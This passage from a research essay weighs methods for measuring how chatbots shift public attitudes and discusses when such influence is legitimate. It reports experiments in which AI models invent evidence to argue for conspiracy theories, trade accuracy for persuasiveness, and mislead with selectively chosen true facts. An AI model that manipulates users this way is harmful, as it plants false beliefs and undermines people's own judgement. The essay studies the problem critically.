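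People can find reasons after changing their minds, so the survey also needs an experiment. A national survey could randomly assign respondents to the neutral, bare-assertion, weak-reasons and strong-reasons groups. If bare assertion and weak reasons each moved people by 3 points and strong reasons moved them by 10, 70 per cent of the 10-point change would be argument-driven. With 1,000 people per group, a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between answers and an earlier measure, the interval around that share would be about 58 to 82 per cent.

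This kind of experiment is feasible now. It would show how a representative sample responds to particular reasons in a survey, but everyday conversations differ from surveys in ways that could change the share considerably.

### Repetition

A researcher with donated chat histories could count how often a chatbot told each resident that the charge cuts traffic, using software that recognises the claim however it is worded. But people ask more about subjects they already care about, so a link between the count and belief would not show that repetition caused the belief.

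A company that runs a chatbot could solve this problem by randomising which claims the chatbot repeats to each user. When users who had consented to the study asked about the charge, the chatbot would restate one true claim from an earlier conversation and leave out another. In a later survey, users would rate how true each claim seems and how much they like the charge. The claims should be new to most residents, because the first few mentions have the largest effect.

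The company could also use the randomness already present in chatbots, which can answer the same question differently because the software selects each word partly by chance. Suppose a resident has read the traffic claim once and then asks another question about the charge. The company could generate the reply 100 times. If the claim appeared in 40 of those versions, the resident had a 40 per cent chance of reading it again. Comparing residents who had the same chance but received different replies would be close to a randomised experiment.

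This method requires the exact version of the model and its full input, including any stored memory of the user, so a donated transcript may not be enough. Replies that contain the claim may also give more reasons for it. The researcher would have to compare replies that are otherwise similar, or the result would again mix repetition with argument.

### Social proof

To study social proof, a survey can ask how many of every 100 residents support the charge, then tell a random half of the respondents the true figure. If people who overestimated support by 10 points and were corrected become 1 point less favourable than people who made the same mistake but weren't corrected, each point of perceived support raises attitudes by about 0.1 points, provided that people believed the correction. With the same assumptions about the answers as before, detecting a 1-point effect would take about 3,500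 people who overestimated support in each group.

The correction shows that perceived support affects attitudes, but not that AI changed those perceptions. To test that, the trial of everyday AI use has to include the same question. If AI use raised people's estimates by 4 points, multiplying by 0.1 would attribute 0.4 points of attitude change to social proof. That calculation fails if the people whose estimates rose are not the ones who respond to corrections. It also leaves out people who mistake a crowd of AI accounts for neighbours, because they may not know that AI influenced them.

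### Source cues and attachment

Experiments with source labels and warnings fit easily into a survey, and a panel can follow people's trust in AI over time. Carrillo and colleagues used an eight-question scale to measure trust before each of four weekly conversations. The part of trust that comes from years of useful answers is much harder to study, because people who have had more useful answers have also read more of the AI's arguments.

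Researchers can also use short scales to estimate how common attachment is. Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate seven statements from 0 to 100, including "I felt connected to the AI during our conversations". In their sample of UK adults, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. A panel of 5,000 people would contain about 200 such daily users, enough to describe them but too few to detect small differences in how their attitudes change.

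A larger sample wouldn't by itself show whether attachment changes attitudes to other subjects, since attached people also talk to the AI more. A company could randomly give consenting users a slightly warmer or colder chatbot for several months and then vary the strength of the reasons it gives. That would measure the effect of moderate attachment. Researchers couldn't ethically create the deep attachment that causes most concern, so its effect on the population is not currently identifiable.

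### Coding errors

Any large study of transcripts or reasons would probably use a language model to code them. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 5 per cent for detecting humour. With some combinations of models and prompts, it was above 65 per cent for classifying political ideology or how a text frames an issue. Coding people's reasons for a policy is probably closer to those tasks than to detecting humour.

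Newer models make fewer mistakes, but *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even frontier models disagree with one another, so the choice of model can change a study's result. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human coders on how to group survey answers almost as well as the coders agreed with each other (0.61 against 0.68 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement). But an average doesn't show whether errors are more common in one group of respondents than in another.

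Suppose 20 per cent of frequent AI users and 20 per cent of other residents mention traffic as a reason for the charge. Frequent users may word this reason more like a chatbot would, so the model detects 95 per cent of their mentions but only 80 per cent of other residents' mentions. The measured rates would be 19 and 16 per cent, and researchers could mistake the 3-point gap for an effect of AI.

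They can correct for this by coding a random sample of answers from each group by hand. If the human coders find the reason 1 percentage point more often than the model does among frequent users and 4 points more often among the others, adding those differences to the model's figures gives 20 per cent in both groups. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes free software for more refined versions of this correction.

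The correction makes the estimates less precise. With 500 hand-coded answers from the other residents, the 4-point adjustment would be uncertain by nearly 2 points either way. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections prevented false discoveries but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. When researchers used only 100 human-coded texts and no model, about 10 per cent of discoveries were false, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when they combined human and model codes without a correction.

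### Scales that mean different things to different people

Scores on a scale are comparable across groups only if people with the same level of trust or attachment give the same answers. Carrillo and colleagues dropped one of their eight trust questions because it did not fit with the rest. When checking the scale, they also excluded 69 people who had never heard of language models and so couldn't have an existing attitude towards them. A city survey would include many such people, and a middling trust score could reflect either mixed experience or none. The survey should ask about use first and let people say they have no opinion.

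The attachment questions need changes too. Kirk and colleagues measured distress with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which makes sense in a trial but not for someone who can open the app anytime. A panel could instead ask how people would feel if they lost access for a month. To check whether groups use the scale the same way, everyone could also rate the same fictional person, such as a woman who felt low all day when her chatbot was offline. If younger residents rate her attachment at 40 and older ones at 60, a score of 50 means different things in the two groups.

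### Missing and private conversations

Whenever researchers request data, some people decline. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to also share their records from a survey site, and 425 did. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, heavier users of companion chatbots were less likely to donate, and donors could first remove sensitive passages, which may well be the ones that reveal attachment.

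Histories from one service also miss people who use another. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but notes that people who mainly use AI through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini do not appear in its data.

Companies have more complete records, but privacy limits what their researchers can do with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week, without reading any private conversations themselves. The models rated each relevant conversation for signs that the user was attached to the AI, relied on it or treated it as an authority. A company could use this method to measure how common these signs are across a large user base.

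However, privacy rules restricted Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow a person across conversations or compare people's views before and after. They detected no case in which the AI had actually led someone to a value judgment at odds with their own values, but they caution that values seldom appear in a transcript and that users who regret following advice may never return to say so. To study changes in values, a company would have to link conversations to survey answers from consenting users, ideally through an independent body that holds both.

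### Survey answers written by AI

Some respondents let a chatbot answer the survey. Sehgal and colleagues compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of the 712,930 submissions these users had made to more than 127,000 studies on the recruitment site Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with only 1 per cent of the submissions. But 55 per cent of the affected submissions included AI content in answers about the respondents themselves, such as their attitudes or preferences. About half involved ratings or multiple-choice questions, where software that checks only written answers would miss the use of ChatGPT.

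AI-written survey answers can be much more common on some recruitment sites than on others. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on two sites and estimated that under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific had used AI for a written answer, compared with over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text to detect AI use. Blocking copy and paste made the answers on Mechanical Turk worse, so detection may be more useful than prevention.

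In a study of AI influence, survey answers written by chatbots can look like persuasion. Sehgal and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to use it in surveys. Suppose chatbots write 2 per cent of frequent users' answers and none of anyone else's, and those answers are 30 points more favourable to the charge than the users' real opinions. Frequent users would then appear 0.6 points more favourable even if chatbots had changed no one's mind. Interviewing part of the sample in person or by phone would show how large this error is.

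### Carrying laboratory shares over to a population

Suppose experiments find that 70 per cent of a chatbot's effect is argument-driven. Applying that share to a city requires assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way in the experiment and in the city. Statisticians call this assumption transportability. Miao, Zhao and Kang (2024), in *Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"*, point out that the data can't confirm it, because it concerns what people would have done under conditions they never experienced.

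Their example is an advertising campaign against Donald Trump that had no effect on turnout in a trial of almost two million voters in five American states. If voters in Georgia differed from those voters only in recorded characteristics, the campaign would have had no effect there either. But very small unrecorded differences could produce an effect in either direction. For example, if 60 per cent of people would vote after seeing the advertisements, raising the odds of voting by 1 per cent raises turnout to 60.24 per cent. Even a change that small can look like a real effect when the true effect is close to zero.

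For an argument share, researchers have to consider at least four possible differences between the laboratory and the city.

- Topics: arguments may account for more of the change on questions of traffic than on questions of fairness. The city's average share should give each topic a weight that reflects how much attitudes changed on it, not how many conversations mentioned it.
- Users: people in experiments have agreed to talk and know that questions will follow. Ung (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, shows that results can still carry over if taking part affects every treatment group equally. That seems unlikely here, because careful reading makes strong reasons more persuasive but may do nothing for bare assertions. Laboratory shares are therefore probably too high for everyday use.
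- Models: the chatbots people use change quickly, and so does how people use them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the share of conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the model rose from about 11 to almost 50 per cent after the release of GPT-4o. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each major new model.
- Amount of argument: suppose a laboratory conversation moves people by 10 points, 7 of them because of its arguments. If an everyday conversation contains a quarter as much argument and the effect shrinks in proportion, the arguments contribute 1.75 points. With the other 3 points unchanged, the share falls from 70 to 37 per cent.

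In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so an estimate of the share of attitude change due to arguments should not be applied to changes in behaviour.

Some published percentages measure how well arguments explain differences in persuasion between versions of a conversation, not how much of the attitude change arguments caused. In the British experiments, the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variability in persuasion between versions, or 75 per cent for models that had only their developers' training. If every version moved people by between 9 and 11 points and the differences exactly followed the number of claims, claims would explain 100 per cent of the variability but might account for only 2 of the 11 points in the most persuasive version.

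### From a total effect to a range

Suppose support for the driving charge rose by 3 points over a year. A randomised trial estimates that AI use caused 1 of those points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. In experiments, the argument share is 50 per cent for questions of fairness and 75 per cent for questions of traffic, and researchers assume that the city's share lies between the two. The argument-driven part is then between 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points and 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2 points.

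This is 7 to 40 per cent of the 3-point change. Most of the uncertainty comes from the trial. If researchers knew AI caused exactly 1 point, the range would narrow to 0.5 to 0.75 points. If they instead knew the share was exactly 60 per cent, the range would still be 0.24 to 0.96 points. Funding a larger trial would therefore improve the estimate more than funding another laboratory experiment.

The range leaves out several kinds of uncertainty, including sampling error in the experimental shares. If each share could be wrong by 12 percentage points, the range would widen to between 0.15 and 1.4 points. The range also assumes that laboratory shares apply outside the laboratory. At the 37 per cent share for conversations with little argument, the lower end would be about 0.15 points even without sampling error.

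Routes can also work against each other. If arguments raised support by 1.5 points while distrust of the chatbot lowered it by 0.5, the total effect would still be 1 point, but arguments would account for 150 per cent of it. If some of the effect appears only when arguments and trust occur together, there is no single correct share to attribute to arguments.

Some of the other 2 points may also come from AI, through spillover that the trial did not measure. Dividing the part of the 1 point that isn't argument-driven among repetition, social proof, source cues and attachment requires separate evidence on each.

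### What to collect first

A city or national statistics office could build up the data in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Add questions to an existing panel at least twice a year. They should cover support for the policy, people's reasons, how many others they think support it, their AI use, and their trust in and attachment to AI.
2. Code a random sample of the reasons by hand, with separate samples for frequent AI users and everyone else, and interview some respondents in person to check for answers written by AI.
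3. Put two experiments into the panel survey, one that corrects perceived support and one that compares bare assertion, weak reasons and strong reasons with a neutral text.
4. Pay panel members to donate their histories from every AI service they use, and link these to their survey answers with their consent.
5. Run a randomised trial of AI use that is large enough to estimate the total effect, with all the earlier questions as outcomes.
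6. Arrange for a company to randomise repetition, warmth and the strength of reasons among consenting users, with an independent body to link the results to the survey.

The last step might cost less per person than the trial, but it requires a company's agreement and much stronger protections for users. The first three steps would already show which routes are plausible, though not how much of the city's attitude change each one caused.

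| Route | Measurable now | Measurable with platform cooperation | Not identifiable at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How many arguments donors receive, and how people respond to weak and strong reasons in a survey | The effect of weak and strong reasons in everyday conversations | The exact share of past attitude change, as opposed to a range |
| Repetition | How often a chatbot repeated a claim to donors | The effect of further mentions on belief and liking | The combined effect of years of repetition by AI and other sources |
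| Social proof | How much support people perceive, and the effect of correcting it | The effect of what a chatbot tells users about majorities | The effect of AI accounts that people take for human |
| Source cue | The effects of labels and warnings, and changes in trust | The effect of presenting the same chatbot differently for months | The effect of trust built up over years |
| Attachment | How common it is, and among whom | The effect of moderately warmer or colder replies over months | The effect of deep attachment on attitudes to other subjects |

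## What the route shows about whether the influence was legitimate

Argument-driven influence is not always legitimate, and influence through repetition or attachment does not always bypass people's judgement. Suppose researchers find that most of the rise in support for the driving charge was argument-driven. Many people would conclude that the chatbot had influenced the city legitimately, because it gave residents reasons and left the judgement to them. If the rise had come from repetition or attachment, the same people would say that the chatbot had bypassed residents' judgement. There is a serious philosophical case for this view, even though it does not hold in general.

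The case starts from a contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. For Simon, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. A common moral objection to manipulation is that it treats a person as a device to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), writes that a manipulator sees reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason that works is as useful as a good one.

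That remark supports the inference less than it seems to, because Mills's manipulator does use reasons. People can weigh a reason carefully even when the manipulator chose it only for its effect.

### Arguments for false conclusions

An AI can argue people into false beliefs about as well as out of them. In four experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The table shows how far belief moved in those experiments, on a scale from 0 to 100.

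| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

None of these experiments varied argument strength, so they can't prove that the false beliefs were argument-driven. But the effect of instructing the AI to be accurate suggests that they were. Averaged over both sides, the instruction reduced the number of substantive checkable claims only from 12.6 to 12.0 per conversation. Yet even in conversations where the AI still defended the theory, it had only 64 per cent of its usual effect. If people had responded only to the number of claims, the effect should hardly have changed. Invented evidence probably persuaded people because it made a stronger argument than the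 truth did, although the comparison with the usual effect is between separately recruited samples.

The instruction also made the AI fail to argue for the theory in 15 per cent of conversations. In those conversations it often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to these cases, but their figures suggest a more even split. If the AI had always complied, it would have raised belief by about 7.6 points, which is 64 per cent of its usual effect. Weaker arguments would account for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and non-compliance for the other 3.

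Developers can build a similar restraint into a model. In the fourth experiment, the prompt allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to defend, and belief fell by 14 points.

On ordinary political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, and not only when the chatbot was prompted for facts. In one training method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or nearly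 seven, were inaccurate. Across all versions, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

The inaccuracy may have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. It may also matter that both sides of a political issue usually have some true evidence, whereas a defender of a false conspiracy theory soon runs short of it.

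Either way, the method comes close to what Mills describes, because candidate replies were chosen for their predicted effect without testing whether they were true. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. By that definition, a chatbot could manipulate people through arguments without intending anything.

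In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that reasoning should still favour the truth. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while rhetoric works for anyone. He limits this to debates where both people have chosen to take part, accept that they may be wrong and can look up simple facts. A chatbot instructed to win does not meet these conditions.

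Even so, arguing for the truth had some advantage in the conspiracy experiments. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. In the fourth, arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect than arguments for it on what people said they would post online.

### Selected facts and too many facts

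Accurate claims can mislead too. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model still raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

Suppose ten cities have introduced a driving charge, and traffic fell in five of them. A resident thinks it equally likely that charges reduce traffic in 80 per cent of cities or in 40 per cent. A chatbot accurately describes the five successes to her but omits the five failures. If she takes the successes for a fair sample, each one doubles the odds in favour of the higher figure, so the odds become 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1. Each failure would have divided the odds by 3, because a failure is three times as likely under the lower figure (60 per cent against 20). With all ten cities, the odds would be 32 to 243, or about 7.6 to 1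 against the higher figure.

The user's reasoning was faultless, and every claim the chatbot made was true. Her attitude would have changed less if the chatbot had cited weaker evidence, so the change was argument-driven. The philosopher Moti Gorin's account of manipulation covers such cases, because he sees manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and such influence can occur without bypassing anyone's rationality.

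One-sidedness isn't always wrong. A resident who knows she is hearing from a campaigner can ask about the other cities or discount what she hears. One-sidedness becomes a problem when she believes the chatbot is giving her a fair summary.

Checking the claims would protect her only partly. The persuasive conversations in the British experiments lasted nine minutes on average, but checking 22 claims at two minutes each would take 44 minutes. If seven of the 22 were false and she checked three at random, she would have a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. But if the chatbot had misled her only by leaving things out, she would find all three claims true.

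### When a cue is good evidence

The other half of the inference assumes that people who follow cues aren't using their judgement. In BMJ's *Nudges in a post truth world* (2017), the philosopher Neil Levy describes the worry behind this assumption, which is that arguments address people as reasoning beings while other influences treat them as mechanisms. In his book *Bad Beliefs*, Levy rejects this contrast for most nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. He argues that these nudges usually work by giving people genuine higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of other evidence. For instance, an engineer's endorsement of the driving charge is a sign that the case for it has survived an expert's scrutiny.

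*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that using a rule of thumb is rational when the cue is correlated with the truth. People accept most testimony without conscious reasoning, but that doesn't make every speaker a manipulator. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason also misses some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of nagging and peer pressure, which people usually notice.

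A cue is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to occur when the claim is true than when it is false. Agreement among neighbours who judge separately is therefore evidence if each is more likely to be right than wrong, but agreement among accounts that post what one operator tells them to is not.

A source's word is good evidence if the source would have said something else had the facts been different. Suppose an adviser endorses 80 per cent of the policies that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. If the charge seemed equally likely to work or fail, the adviser's endorsement makes the odds 4 to 1 that it works. A chatbot instructed to support the charge would endorse it either way, so its endorsement leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The chatbot's good record on recipes and tax forms doesn't change that, though it may well make residents more likely to believe the chatbot.

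People may not be able to judge from their own trust in AI whether it has misled them. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose AI had argued for the theory, and by 0.37 among those whose AI had argued against it. A pooled analysis of all four experiments favours the AI that argued against the theory, so it is unclear which kind gains more trust. But people whose AI had argued for the theory trusted AI more afterwards than before, at least until they learned that it had misled them.

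Repeated reports are good evidence when they have separate origins. If two journalists each count the cars and both find less traffic, a resident has more reason to believe it than if only one had counted. A chatbot that makes the same claim on Monday and Thursday is more like one journalist publishing the same story twice. Familiarity can still be a rough guide to truth where true claims circulate more than false ones, but it is less reliable when a chatbot repeats a claim regardless of its truth.

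Attachment is the hardest cue to defend, since fondness for a chatbot has no connection with traffic. Yet Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, because children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They think it is harmful when people end up with false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. A fact-check wouldn't reveal the harm in their example of someone who knows that a forest matters ecologically but, under pressure they don't notice, adopts an AI's view that economic needs come first.

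### What else a verdict requires

To judge whether the chatbot influenced residents legitimately, an investigator would need to know at least five things besides the route.

| What to find out | Why the route doesn't settle it | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | People can weigh false claims carefully | Check the claims in the conversations |
| Balance | True claims may support only one side | Ask experts from both sides what the chatbot left out |
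| Disclosure | Residents may not know that the chatbot had a goal | Show a random group its instructions |
| The chance to answer back | Strong reasons can come too fast to question | See whether the chatbot answers objections and concedes good ones |
| Who chose the message | Someone may have picked the reasons only for their effect | Examine the instructions and training, and who gains |

Measuring the size of an attitude change can't replace examining how it came about. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They found that how often an AI used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. They therefore separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, since either can occur without the other. In the first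 conspiracy experiment, 12 per cent of the claims the AI made against the theories were false, so some people may have given up a false belief for a bad reason.

User satisfaction doesn't show that the influence was legitimate. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Telling people about an attempt to influence them can show how much of its effect depended on concealment. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, about half of the attitude change remained, so at least that half did not depend on concealment.

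Who chooses the message matters more for a whole culture than for one chatbot. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to find and exploit people's biases more efficiently, and warn that it might eventually override human judgement and values. But much of their argument about culture is that ideas have so far needed people to create and spread them, which has kept culture roughly compatible with human interests. That protection would weaken if AI systems did most of the creating and spreading, even if people weighed every argument they met. Evidence that attitude change was argument-driven would therefore answer only part of their concern.

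### Why the route still matters

Defenders of the inference can reply that people can check a reason, whereas a feeling of familiarity gives them nothing to check. If a resident supports the charge because traffic fell by a fifth in another city, she or anyone else can look up the count, and she can drop the reason if it is wrong.

The corrections in the conspiracy experiments give this reply some support. After the AI had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the corrections came immediately and did more than withdraw claims. No comparison group had acquired the same belief through repetition or attachment, so the experiments can't show that beliefs based on arguments are easier to correct. And if a chatbot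 has only left things out, there is no false claim to withdraw, so someone would have to tell the resident about the other five cities.

People can also check some cues. A resident can learn that twenty supporters were all one model, but she would probably need the site's operator to tell her, whereas she can reread the chatbot's arguments herself or show them to someone who disagrees. This is a good reason to prefer influence that works through arguments, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular argument is honest.
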